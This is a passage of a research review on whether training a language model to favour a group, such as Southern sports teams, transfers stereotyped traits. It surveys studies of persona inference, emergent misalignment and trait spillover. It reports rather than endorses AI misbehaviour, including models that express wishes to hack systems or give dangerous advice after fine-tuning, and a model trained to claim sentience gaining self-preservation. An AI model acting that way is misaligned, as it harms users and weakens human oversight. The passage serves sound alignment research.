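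The label may have helped by giving the model something to attach the facts to. In another task, the researchers mixed examples of two functions without naming either, and the model did better than the baselines but still poorly. Questions about "your favourite team" do supply a label of sorts, the Assistant itself.

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, showed that models can infer something about themselves in this way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to always choose a risky option over a safe one, using examples that avoided words such as "risk". When they asked the model for one word to describe its attitude to risk, its answer was "bold" 54 percent of the time, and nearly all its other answers were words like "aggressive" and "reckless". A second copy, trained on the same questions with the answers reversed, always answered "cautious". The difference between the two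 copies therefore comes from the choices themselves.

This is good evidence that a model can summarise the behaviour it has learned, but not that it acquires other traits as well, because "bold" only describes what the training taught. A model trained to favour Southern teams might likewise be able to report that preference without taking on any other Southern traits.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) ran the closest test of whether a model can infer a named character from behaviour. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies fitted one of the chatbots, and asked for its name. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o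 called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent with no earlier replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and became less likely to call itself Axolotl after replies in Axolotl's style. GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues put the behaviour into the training data, as training a model to favour a group does. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o over seven rounds on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. In the copy already trained on descriptions of the chatbots, half the words began with vowels after four rounds, while a copy without that training took seven. So training on a description of a character does seem to make the character's behaviour easier to learn.

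The model's statements about its own identity fit the view less well. It called itself Axolotl more often after the first two rounds of training on replies, but the rate fell in most later rounds, and by round six it was lower than before that training began. Meanwhile, the model's behaviour kept becoming more like Axolotl's. Imran and colleagues point out that the model may just have been forgetting the earlier training data, including the name. Either way, the character's name can't have sustained the behaviour, which grew even as the model used the name less.

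Larger models usually did better in these experiments, so today's models can probably make such inferences more reliably. But a model can infer a character without adopting it. A capable model could recognise the pattern in Terry's data at once and conclude only that someone wants it to name Southern teams.

### What the view predicts for favouring

If a model learns to favour a group by inferring a character, it should shift towards the group's stereotype on many traits at once, and by similar proportions. In the worked example, the weight of the Southern fan rises by 27 percentage points, so every trait, from support for gun rights to a liking for country music, should move roughly 27 percent of the way from the Assistant's usual rate to the fan's. If one trait moved all the way while the others did not move, the change would be hard to attribute to a character.

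On this view the model plays one character at a time, so its answers within a conversation should also be correlated. For two political questions with the rates in the table, a model that is a mixture of characters should answer both conservatively in about 12 percent of conversations, compared with only about 6 percent if each answer were an independent draw at the new average rate. Models also tend to stay consistent with what they have already said, so an experimenter would need to account for this, for example by comparing the results with those of a control model.

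The wording of the training questions should also matter. If they ask for "a team from the South" instead of "your favourite team", the same 99 replies are no longer evidence about the speaker, and any stereotype transfer should disappear. This case is comparable to training on insecure code that the user openly requested. The effect should grow if the data contain several unrelated tastes that point to the same kind of person. The model should also describe itself differently, perhaps by claiming to have grown up in Georgia.

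The view is less clear about which character to expect when a model is trained to favour a company or country. Loyal customers, salespeople and the company's own chatbot all praise its products. A model trained to recommend one brand of running shoe might pick up an advertiser's manner and none of the customers' traits. Similarly, praise for a country could come from a patriot or a tourist board. An experimenter who measured only the typical customer's or citizen's traits could therefore miss a change of character.

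### Whether models really make this inference

The main objection is that Bayes' theorem may describe the results without describing what happens inside the model. Someone who can freely choose the characters and priors could fit the calculation to almost any outcome after the fact. If a model becomes more conservative, they can say the Southern fan became more probable, and if it doesn't, they can say the assistant with one new preference explained the data well enough.

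Fine-tuning makes many small adjustments to the model's weights, each of which makes the training replies a little more likely. It doesn't calculate how probable each character is. Someone who treated text as evidence would learn as much from one clear sentence about Pangolin as from 300 versions of it. But in the experiment by Berglund and colleagues, the model learned almost nothing from one sentence repeated 300 times and noticeably more from 300 rewordings, although the rewordings added no facts about the chatbot's task.

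Some changes also spread beyond the character that the training was about. The risk-seeking model of Betley and colleagues became more likely to describe other people, such as "my friend Lucy", as risk-seeking too, though the effect was weaker than for the model itself. If the model had revised only its picture of the Assistant, its answers about Lucy should have stayed the same. Adding examples in which a few other people had ordinary attitudes to risk almost completely prevented the spread, even to people who weren't in those examples. A model can evidently learn that a trait belongs to one character, but it may need examples of other characters who lack the trait, and Terry's examples, as described, include only the Assistant.

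Berglund and colleagues saw something similar. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its replies, to make a model answer in German as the chatbot Pangolin. Afterwards, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

Marks and colleagues accept part of this objection. They find it somewhat too strong to say that a fine-tuned model is still purely a predictor of text, with revised beliefs about who is speaking. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a *user's* message in which a coin toss decided between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water supply. The model chose the result that led to the harmless task 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained model typically gave each result about equal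 probability. The Assistant's preferences don't affect how a coin lands, so fine-tuning would not have changed a pure predictor's answer. One explanation that Marks and colleagues offer is that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes.

They have a more general reason to expect personas to matter anyway. Pretraining has already taught the model to imitate a huge range of people, and reusing those abilities is a simpler way to fit new dialogues than learning new ones from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different animals. The argument makes it plausible that fine-tuning draws on existing characters, but it doesn't show that the model adopts a whole character when a small part of one would fit the data.

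Imran and colleagues describe two ways a model could get from German replies to the name Pangolin. It could reason in two hidden steps, from the replies to a description ("answers in German") and then from the description to the name. Or training could have placed the name and the description close together in the model's internal representations, so that activating one partly activates the other. Only the first mechanism would let the model answer questions such as which chatbot would *not* have written the replies. In a model trained to favour a group, the second mechanism would allow "Clemson" to activate "gun rights" without the model inferring a character.

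The calculation would do more than describe results if it could predict them in advance. With an open model, researchers can measure most of its terms before any fine-tuning. They can prompt the model to play a Southern fan, a coastal fan and an assistant with a new favourite team, record how probable the training replies are for each character, and then ask each character the political questions. They would then have to estimate only the priors, and a single set of priors would have to predict the changes in every trait. None of the experiments above ran this test.

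## The view that training moves traits without any group being inferred

The second main view is that fine-tuning changes a model's habits and traits directly, and would change them in much the same way if the model learned to favour another group. For example, a model trained to favour Southern teams could become more conservative without inferring anything about Southerners.

An explanation needs to make predictions that could fail, because how plausible it sounds is a poor guide to whether it is right. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, asked machine learning researchers to predict the side effects of training on 64 datasets. The researchers were right 63 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. A frontier model was right 86 percent of the time, so side effects follow some pattern, but people are bad at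 seeing it.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Terry suggests that the model may have lost its habit of denying that it has opinions. The political opinions that then appear may have been there all along. If so, training on favourite colours should have the same effect as training on favourite teams. The change should also be largest on questions that the model used to avoid, and close to zero where it already gave a direct answer.

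Fine-tuning may also weaken the effects of the model's assistant training, or its ability to give coherent answers (some answers from Terry's fine-tuned models were incoherent). If so, the model should move towards its base version whichever group it favours, and move further with more training.

The remaining possibility is that traits are linked to one another inside the model. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that adding a "nervous" direction to a model's internal activity made it more nervous and also more careless, with the rise in carelessness 18 percent as large as the rise in nervousness. The experiment involved no group and no training. On this view, if naming a favourite team makes a model more partisan, traits linked to partisanship should change too, and by the same amount for Clemson as for a coastal team.

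All three explanations predict a shared part and no group part in the matched-pair test, so a clear group part would count against all of them.

### Whether fine-tuning wears down the Assistant

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues that emergent misalignment is mostly the loss of earlier training. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the assistant, and the assistant after further training on insecure code. One test measured the probability each version assigned to a reply in which the model wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The assistant assigned this reply a much lower probability than the other two, which assigned it very similar probabilities. When asked to continue "I wish I could", the assistant strongly favoured words like "help", while the other two spread their predictions more widely and included words like "control".

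The main difficulty for this explanation is that training on the same insecure code does little damage when the user has asked for it. If the training simply wore down the Assistant, the user's reasons shouldn't matter. Giordani found that requested and unrequested insecure code push the model's weights in different and sometimes opposite directions, and takes this as a sign that the model responds to the intent behind the code. The inferred-character view would also predict that intent matters.

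There is better evidence that harmless data can weaken a model's earlier training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples, about as many as Terry used, can substantially weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. But this doesn't always happen. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), long fine-tuning on harmless data did not return models to the level of alignment they had at the end of pretraining. The effect can also be slight. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adopts Giordani's explanation, but it also cites tests by Dickson in which nine open models gave misaligned answers only 0.68 percent of the time after training on insecure code, up from 0.07 percent before.

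### How much one trait moves another

Hunter and colleagues made the most thorough study of spillover, covering 24 traits that include narcissism, cooperation, risk-taking, care for animals and claiming to be sentient. They raised each trait in up to four ways: an instruction in the system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning with the trait's score as the reward. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

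After each run, GPT-5.6-luna rated the model's answers from 0 to 100 on every trait, using at least 100 test questions per trait. The researchers converted each rating *s* to log-odds:

logit((*s* + 0.5) / 101), where logit(*q*) = log(*q* / (1 − *q*))

The researchers averaged the log-odds over the questions for each trait and divided by the standard deviation of the log-odds for that trait. The spillover from trait A to trait B is the change in B's score when A is raised. Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 96 counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 72. To keep the tests separate, the researchers also replaced questions whose sample answers differed too much on traits the questions were not meant to measure.

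Across 237 successful runs, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the target trait (median ratio 0.27), and they moved further when the target trait did. Sizeable side effects are therefore normal even when the training has nothing to do with a group. Their direction is harder to predict. The table shows how well various forecasts matched the side effects of supervised fine-tuning. A rank correlation of 1 means the forecast put all the changes in the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the actual one.

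| Forecast based on | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Drift: the trait's average change when other traits are trained | 0.58 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given no theory | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
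| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| The reverse experiment (raise B, measure A) | 0.18 |

The high score for drift supports the view that fine-tuning weakens the effects of assistant training. In Qwen3.5-9B, the pattern of drift across the 24 traits correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant. But the score probably overstates how much of the change is independent of what was trained. Drift is an average over the particular traits in the study, which include narcissism, spitefulness and power-seeking, so it includes some effects those traits share. Training on neutral data reduced Qwen3.5-9B's care for the user by 0.34, compared with 0.99 for the average training run, and was also much less useful for forecasting.

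The model that writes the training examples can also cause a shared shift. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers from other models, which were not written to show any particular trait. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers when that model was Qwen3-8B (a correlation of 0.90) or GPT-4.1 mini (0.71). The correlation for Nemotron's answers was 0.38, no better than chance. If one model writes the praise for two rival companies, both datasets may therefore pass on that model's habits.

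### Where human psychology goes wrong

If the model infers a human-like character, traits that go together in people should also move together in the model. Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 forecast spillover based on the psychological literature, which gave the correlation of 0.32. The three models' own spillover patterns correlate with each other at about 0.69, so the researchers say that human psychology captures roughly half of what is predictable. Measured as variance explained, the share is closer to a fifth. The forecast depended on Claude's reading of the literature and on rough matches between model traits and human ones, so a better forecast might capture more.

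Predictions from human psychology failed most strikingly for cooperation. Training a model to be cooperative raised its compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and its punitiveness by 0.62, and lowered its agreeableness and its care for the user by 0.52 each. Human psychology predicts the opposite in all four cases. Some of this is probably drift, which in Qwen3.5-9B also raised compliance and reduced care for the user. Someone who had trained only the cooperative model could easily have explained the result by saying it had become a servile accomplice.

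Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest effect of any benign trait on a concerning one. Human correlations can't help explain this, because people don't differ in whether they are sentient. The two traits could be linked directly, but a character would explain the result equally well, because computers that become sentient in science fiction often resist being switched off. This training is also closer to teaching a model to claim an identity than to teaching it to favour a group.

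The results also fit poorly with the simplest version of direct links, in which spillover depends only on how closely two traits are aligned inside the model and so should be about equal in both directions. Training spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. Training honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training narcissism hardly affected honesty and humility. An inference about character can be unequal in this way, because most arsonists are reckless but few reckless people are arsonists. Reinforcement learning gave more symmetric results, with a correlation of 0.56 between the two directions.

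Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive". If its strong form were true, all the side effects of training would come from a change in the Assistant's character, so raising the same trait by different methods should have similar side effects. But for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, side effects were easier to predict from the same method on a different model than from a different method on the same model. A defender could reply that 50 written answers and a reward are different evidence about the speaker, so they suggest different characters. That may be true, but it makes the account harder to test.

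Hunter and colleagues gave Claude a series of theories to base its forecasts on, including the persona selection model and the direct-link theory that spillover follows the angles between trait directions. None clearly improved on forecasts made without a theory.

None of the 24 traits is a preference for a group. The study therefore gives an idea of how much training a model to favour a group might change unrelated traits, but it can't show whether the direction of that change would depend on the group.

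### Changing character or losing the ability to play one

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) ask whether harmful training gives the Assistant a darker character or damages the model's ability to represent characters at all. They call this damage "persona-model collapse" and note that both could happen at once.

The researchers tested four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, before and after fine-tuning on insecure code, with secure code as a control. Each model played 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answered a 30-item moral questionnaire ten times in each role. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19 percent of the time. This rose to 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after insecure code. Consistency, measured as the inverse of the variation between repeated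 answers, fell by an average of 75 percent after insecure code and 60 percent after secure code.

A general loss of ability doesn't explain this. None of the four models did detectably worse on a broad knowledge test after training on insecure code, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple lookup task with the same answer format. The changes don't look like a switch to a villain character either. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness, but the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly.

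"Collapse" may be too strong a word, though. Training on insecure code moved the average answers of different personas further apart, so the personas became cruder and less stable but not more alike. Costa and Vicente found some evidence of merging inside Qwen3-235B, where differences between personas were spread over fewer independent directions. The effect was clear only near the model's output, where the effective number of directions was 10.5 percent lower than in the original model.

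Questionnaires are also a weak way to measure this. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models with about 21,000 people on a personality test. The models differed mainly in response bias, a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the item measures, whereas people differed mainly in their traits. So more extreme ratings could partly reflect a change in how a model uses the scale.

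The secure-code results matter most for favouring, because they show that harmless training can make answers much more extreme and less stable. A model trained on team names might then look like a partisan on some political questions only because it had stopped using the middle of the scale. If so, a control model trained on neutral preferences should show the same change.

### Odd tastes and crude answers

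Most experiments on emergent misalignment use harmful training examples, but two posted on the online forum LessWrong used harmless ones. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. In one example, the model says it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. The trained model gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions 15.9 percent of the time. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that Terry used.

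This is close to favouring, since the model learns only what to like. Woodruff also tested whether voicing opinions is enough to cause misalignment, by training a control on popular tastes expressed in the same contexts and with the same force. The control showed much less misalignment, so the content of the preferences must matter.

It is less clear how it matters. One commenter suggested that the model had picked up an edgy character who enjoys giving perverse answers, and proposed training on unpopular tastes that the speaker admits with embarrassment. Woodruff had already found that mild, well-explained preferences also cause misalignment, which counts somewhat against this explanation, although mild answers differ from embarrassed ones. Another commenter argued that models learn aesthetic and moral norms together, so training a model against one kind also pushes it against the other,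 without it adopting any character. A third wondered whether the model had just learned to say unpopular things, and suggested testing it on opinions that are unpopular but ethical.

*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025) describes a cruder experiment, done in an afternoon. The author trained GPT-4.1 nano on 200 correct but scatological answers, such as "Dog poo" when asked what one might find on a pavement. The model then occasionally gave harmful answers, such as saying it wanted to hack into government systems or telling a bored user to mix cleaning products. Evans commented that harmless fine-tuning alone can cause 1 to 2 percent misalignment on the test questions. The author then trained a control model on ordinary answers to the same training questions, and it gave fewer harmful replies.

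That control has a flaw that could also affect experiments on favouring. The training loss, which measures how improbable the training answers are under the model, started at about 6 for the crude answers and 3 for the ordinary ones, and both fell to about 1. The crude answers therefore changed the model more, whatever their content. The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, because another user rewrote the crude answers in mystical language, and these versions started at a loss of about 7 but caused less misalignment. It would still be sensible to check that the starting losses are similar for a matched pair of favoured groups, since a model that already favours one of two teams has less to learn when trained to favour that team.

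In the comments on this post, one reader suggested that the training had undone the model's safety training. Another replied that base models have read so many chatbot transcripts that they already know how an assistant behaves. On this account, crude answers suggest that the speaker isn't a normal assistant, and the smallest change from a normal assistant that explains them is an "evil version of ChatGPT". The second reader also had DeepSeek-V3.1-Base play a chatbot and answer some of the test questions. Only one or two of about 30 replies were alarming, which is informal evidence that going back to the base model wouldn't be enough to make a model act evil.

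### Spread to similar questions

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment can be explained without a change of character, because training affects a model's answer to a question more when the question is closer to the training data. They measured how far each of 822 real chat prompts was from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activity. After harmful fine-tuning, the more distant prompts received less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data while keeping the content, for example by having the model write a function that returns its favourite music, reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average.

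Li and colleagues found no such consistent pattern in models prompted to act evil, so they reject the idea that harmful training produces a general evil persona. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* similarly reports that misalignment varies a lot between types of question. These findings are good evidence against a complete switch of character but weaker evidence against a mixture of characters, since a new character could appear mostly in conversations that resemble the training data. The contrast between prompting and fine-tuning also does not appear in every model. In OLMo-3.1, the correlation was −0.66 for the evil prompt and −0.65 for fine-tuning.

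If the effect of favouring on an answer depends on how similar that answer is to the training data, training on sports teams should change answers about favourite bands more than answers about tax policy, even if the stereotype has equally strong implications for both.

Similarity doesn't explain why the effects of training spread when a model could learn the narrow task alone. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) argues that they spread because general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution than misbehaving only on the training task, though a model can learn to do either. This explanation may not apply to training a model to favour a group, because "name a Southern team" is already about as simple as a rule can be, whereas a general rule can replace thousands of separate pieces of bad advice.

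### Whether linked traits amount to a character

Supporters of the inferred-character view can accept much of this evidence and still ask where the links between traits come from. If the links come from text about people, they may be how the model stores characters. A shift in linked traits would then be a change of character, and the two views would partly describe the same thing.

The links between traits do resemble human impressions. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, used millions of ratings of fictional characters to find which of 385 traits people think go together. They then extracted a direction for each trait from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the relations between those directions correlated with the human pattern at 0.77. The prompts used to extract the directions named well-known characters, which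 may have raised the correlation. On a smaller set of traits, it was 0.78 with the names and 0.64 without them. The human ratings are particularly relevant to stereotypes because they record impressions of characters, not the traits of real people.

Models' answers resemble human ones less consistently. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) prompted three models with combinations of traits and compared how traits were related in their answers with how they are related in people. The correlation was 0.43 for DeepSeek-V3.2, not far below the 0.56 between two groups of people, but only 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) found that models reproduce the direction of human trait correlations but exaggerate their strength, much as they exaggerate the differences between parties.

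Researchers also disagree about how closely traits are tied together inside a model. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that the directions for the Big Five, the five broad traits of standard personality tests, are nearly independent. This result may not extend to other traits, since psychologists chose the Big Five partly because they overlap so little. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found correlations between some of the five, and removing the overlap between the directions made steering much less effective, which suggests that the overlap is part of how the model represents the traits.

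Hunter and colleagues' results also partly support this view. They found three clusters of traits that recurred in all three models. One ranges from agreeableness and care for others to punitiveness and spitefulness, and would be familiar to a psychologist. Another combines sycophancy with narcissism, power-seeking and claims of superintelligence, which is a less familiar kind of person.

Even if a model stores a character as links between traits, favouring a group need not activate those links, because the model would still have to get from team names to at least one of the group's traits. Links between pairs of traits also can't represent every character, because some characters, such as a mafia boss who dotes on his grandchildren, combine traits that rarely occur together.

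Unusual combinations of traits could therefore help to separate the two views. Suppose that training on Southern teams raises support for gun rights, and that the model generally associates gun rights with coldness but Southerners with warmth. The model would then become colder if traits are linked directly, and warmer if it has inferred a Southerner.

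## Whether favouring a group is enough: the sports-team experiment

Training two copies of a model to favour groups with opposite stereotypes should move the copies apart if the inferred-character view is right, and together if the rival view is right. The sports-team experiment that Terry posted in January 2026 comes closest to this comparison, because its training data contain only preferences. The two copies moved together, but for several reasons this is fairly weak evidence against the inferred-character view.

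### Training and questions

Both datasets repeat one question, "What's your favorite sports team?", and vary only the reply. Terry included all available professional teams from each region, but only colleges with a national reputation. A college's football, basketball and baseball teams count as three separate examples.

The fine-tuning used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. Terry set the LoRA rank, which controls how many weights are added, to 32 and the learning rate to 0.0002, and used the default settings of the training service, Together AI, for almost everything else. Four passes through the data exposed each model to just under 400 team names.

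Terry registered nine questions in advance. Eight asked how much the model supports gay marriage, ICE (the US immigration enforcement agency), abortion, the second amendment, immigration, taxpayer-funded social welfare, the Democratic Party and the Republican Party. The ninth asked how big a problem climate change is. Each question asked for a number from 0 to 9 with no elaboration, and the model could produce only one token, the unit in which models read and write text.

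Terry read the probability the model assigned to each answer instead of sampling many answers. The service returned only the five most probable tokens, so Terry rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. If the five had probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, a total of 0.90, the first would become 0.44. The average calculated this way is almost exact when the model puts 99 percent on one digit, but less accurate when its answers are spread out. If the missing 10 percent in the example belonged to digits five points above the average of the visible ones, the true average would be half a point higher than the calculated one.

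### What the two models answered

The original model put more than 95 percent of its probability on a single digit for eight of the nine questions, and more than 99 percent for five of them. Both fine-tuned models spread their answers more widely. On some questions the answers stayed centred on the original one, but on others the centre moved by several points.

The Southern and coastal models usually gave similar answers, with no clear partisan lean, although Terry had expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal. Both models' answers supported the second amendment more than the original model's did, which is usually a conservative position, but they also supported abortion, which is usually a liberal one.

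Terry then picked out answers that looked radical compared with the original model's:

| Question | Both models | Southern only | Coastal only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gay marriage | 1 | | |
| ICE | 0 | | |
| Abortion | 9 | | 0 |
| Second amendment | 9 | | |
| Social welfare | | 9 | |
| Democratic Party | 0 | 7 | |
| Republican Party | 0 | | |
| Climate change | 6 | | |

These are answers the models sometimes gave, not their average positions, and some conflict. The coastal model's list has both 0 and 9 for abortion, and the Southern model's has both 0 and 7 for the Democratic Party. A model that had taken on one person's politics would probably be more consistent, although one that had taken on a mixture of several characters might not be.

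The three answers listed for one model but not the other all go against the stereotype. The coastal model sometimes completely rejected abortion, while the Southern model sometimes fully supported social welfare and sometimes gave the Democrats a 7. But three independent differences would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance, so this is not good evidence of a reversed effect.

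### How the models explained themselves

For each radical answer, Terry inserted the digit into the conversation as the model's own reply, asked why it had chosen that number, and collected 50 explanations. The original Qwen model sorted these into five categories:

- incoherent text
- discussion of the topic that doesn't explain the number
- an explanation that contradicts the number
- a statement that the model meant a different number
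- a real justification.

The Southern model's explanations for rating gay marriage at 1 fell into at least three of these categories. It wrote in one explanation that it did not support gay marriage, in another that the answer should have been 9, and in a third that "Marriage equality is a basic human right". The coastal model explained its rating of 9 for abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Its replies were incoherent more often than the Southern model's, and its coherent replies contained fewer justifications.

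The fine-tuned models' poor explanations of their radical answers don't show that those answers were noise, because the training seems to have damaged the models' ability to explain any number. Terry also asked about three answers that the original model usually gives: 9 for gay marriage, and 5 for both social welfare and the Republican Party. The original model almost always justified them, typically after a disclaimer that an AI has no personal opinions, but the fine-tuned models had trouble explaining these too.

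The inserted digit may also have been one the model rarely gives. If a model rarely rates gay marriage at 1, it is reasonable for it to disown that answer when asked about it.

### The matched-pair test applied

The experiment found no clear group part, as defined in the matched-pair test, so it gives no evidence of stereotype transfer. This judgment comes from looking at Terry's graphs of the probabilities, because Terry gives no statistical test of the differences.

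The shared part of the movement is harder to interpret. It could be drift, since the experiment had no control trained on neutral preferences to rule that out, and some of it may not be a change of opinion. The original model already gave gay marriage the highest possible score, so any wider spread of answers lowers the average and looks like a shift to the right. Where the original model answered 5, the same spread would leave the average roughly unchanged.

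The form of the training data could cause this spread. In Terry's datasets, the same question has nearly 100 different correct replies, and the model fits them best by giving each a probability of about 1 percent. If training also made the model spread its probability across more answers to other short questions, a model that used to answer 9 almost every time would start to give other digits as well. Terry does not discuss this explanation, but training a model to name one team in reply to 99 differently worded questions could test it. If the explanation is right, that model's political answers should stay concentrated.

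### Why the prediction may have failed

Terry's main suggestion, that the models learned to state opinions, could explain at most part of the change. It could explain movement away from the middle of the scale, since a 5 for the Republican Party may be a polite way of not answering. It does not explain the lower ratings for gay marriage, because a 9 is already a firm opinion.

It also explains only why both models moved, not why they failed to move apart. The simplest explanation would be that the team a person supports is a poor guide to their politics. Many of the professional teams in the South play in big cities such as Atlanta and Houston, which vote Democratic, and people of all parties follow college football. But the experiment depends on how Qwen portrays these fans, and Terry did not report asking the original model to answer the nine questions as a Clemson fan and as, say, a Boston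 fan. If those answers were the same, there would have been no stereotype to transfer, so the experiment could not have tested whether stereotypes transfer.

Short answers can have broad effects when they reveal more about who would give them. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model trained only to name a city when given a number, such as "Danzig" for 91. Nothing in its data was nationalist, but the model began to bring up German nationalism and the imperial and Nazi eras unprompted. The brevity of Terry's examples therefore can't fully explain the result. "Danzig" is the German name of a city that has been Polish since 1945. Few people today would use it, or a 19th-century name for a bird, without a reason, whereas anyone might name Clemson.

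Such cues have much less effect when they appear only in the prompt. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that examples in a prompt could give models the persona of a US president or the Terminator, but that examples from the German city, Israeli dish and bird name datasets did not produce the effect. This limits a quick check that Graham and colleagues recommend, which is to put a few training examples in the prompt and see which way the answers shift. If a list of team names in the prompt did not shift the answers, fine-tuning on it still might, as Graham and colleagues warn for other data.

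The two groups of teams may also have overlapped. Clemson is in South Carolina, which is both Southern and on the coast, as are Florida, Georgia and much of the rest of the region. Terry describes one dataset as teams from the American South and the other as teams from coastal states, but doesn't say where teams that fit both descriptions went. If they were in both datasets, the two models learned many of the same answers and would have been similar for that reason alone.

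The overlap was probably limited, because the coastal list has only 98 examples. If it included the coastal South, it would contain most of the 99 Southern examples plus all the teams from California, New York and New England, and should be much longer. Terry probably left most Southern teams off the coastal list, though a few states could still be on both lists, and even a partial overlap would make the models more similar.

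The effect of training may also weaken on topics further from the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions further in meaning from those conversations, although the training still affected a task on gender bias. But that training was openly political. Favourite teams have little to do with abortion, so any effect on answers about abortion could be too small to detect.

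The models may also have learned only what to say after one particular question, rather than to favour Southern or coastal teams in general. Terry reports no check with other wordings, such as asking which side the model hopes will win a game between Clemson and Boston College. Such a check matters because training sometimes fails at its direct aim. In the later study by Hunter and colleagues, 24 of 240 attempts to raise a trait failed to move it by the minimum amount the researchers had set.

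Woodruff's experiment probably rules out the explanation that this model is too rigid for a taste to change its other behaviour, because training on unpopular tastes made the same Qwen model broadly misaligned. However, Woodruff's models learned preferences across many areas from varied questions, and did not favour any group.

### What a null result of this size can exclude

Two models trained on exactly the same data will still differ somewhat, because training involves chance. Let *s* be the standard deviation of a model's average rating across repeated runs, and let *n* be the number of runs for each group. The difference between the two groups then has a 95 percent margin of error of about

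1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

Terry ran each condition once, so *s* is unknown. If *s* were 1 point on the 0 to 9 scale, the margin would be 2.8 points with one run per condition, 1.2 with five and 0.6 with twenty.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Qwen's typical Southern fan would rate support for gun rights at 8 and its typical coastal fan at 5. If each model took on its fan's character completely, their ratings would differ by 3 points, which a single run of each could just about reveal. If each model were 70 percent the usual Assistant and 30 percent fan, the difference would be 0.9 points, and it would take about ten runs of each to bring the margin of error below that. The experiment is therefore better at ruling out a complete change of character than a partial one. Averaging over nine questions helps only if the chance differences are independent, but a run that happens to come out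 conservative on one question is likely to do so on others.

Some evidence suggests that chance matters a lot in experiments like this. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes attempts to repeat four cases in which successive rounds of fine-tuning had strengthened a trait. The researchers changed only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. The increase appeared again in five of ten attempts for sycophancy and in none of ten for another trait. The researchers had picked these cases because the trait had increased, so we should expect some failures to repeat it. But the same selection happens whenever researchers notice a surprising result in a single run.

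The result may also depend on the model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned copies of a model, saved at different points in its pretraining, on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, so a null result for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct might not hold even for closely related models.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) used a more thorough design. The researchers trained pairs of models on feedback from mostly Democratic or mostly Republican users, then tested them on a topic left out of training, with five training runs per condition and two neutral prompt formats. They measured how often the two models chose different answers and, separately, whether those differences followed party lines. The models also differed on topics absent from training, but this transfer was weaker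 and less consistent in other model families than in Qwen. The study doesn't test whether favouring a group is enough, because feedback from partisans contains their political views. However, its results make it less likely that Terry's result reflects a general inability of Qwen models to connect one political topic with another.

Terry's experiment also measured only political opinions, using single-digit ratings. A Southern character might show in politeness, religion, music or turns of phrase, which a one-token rating cannot show. The short format is less of a problem for the political questions, because it resembles the training examples, which should make it easier for any effect to carry over.

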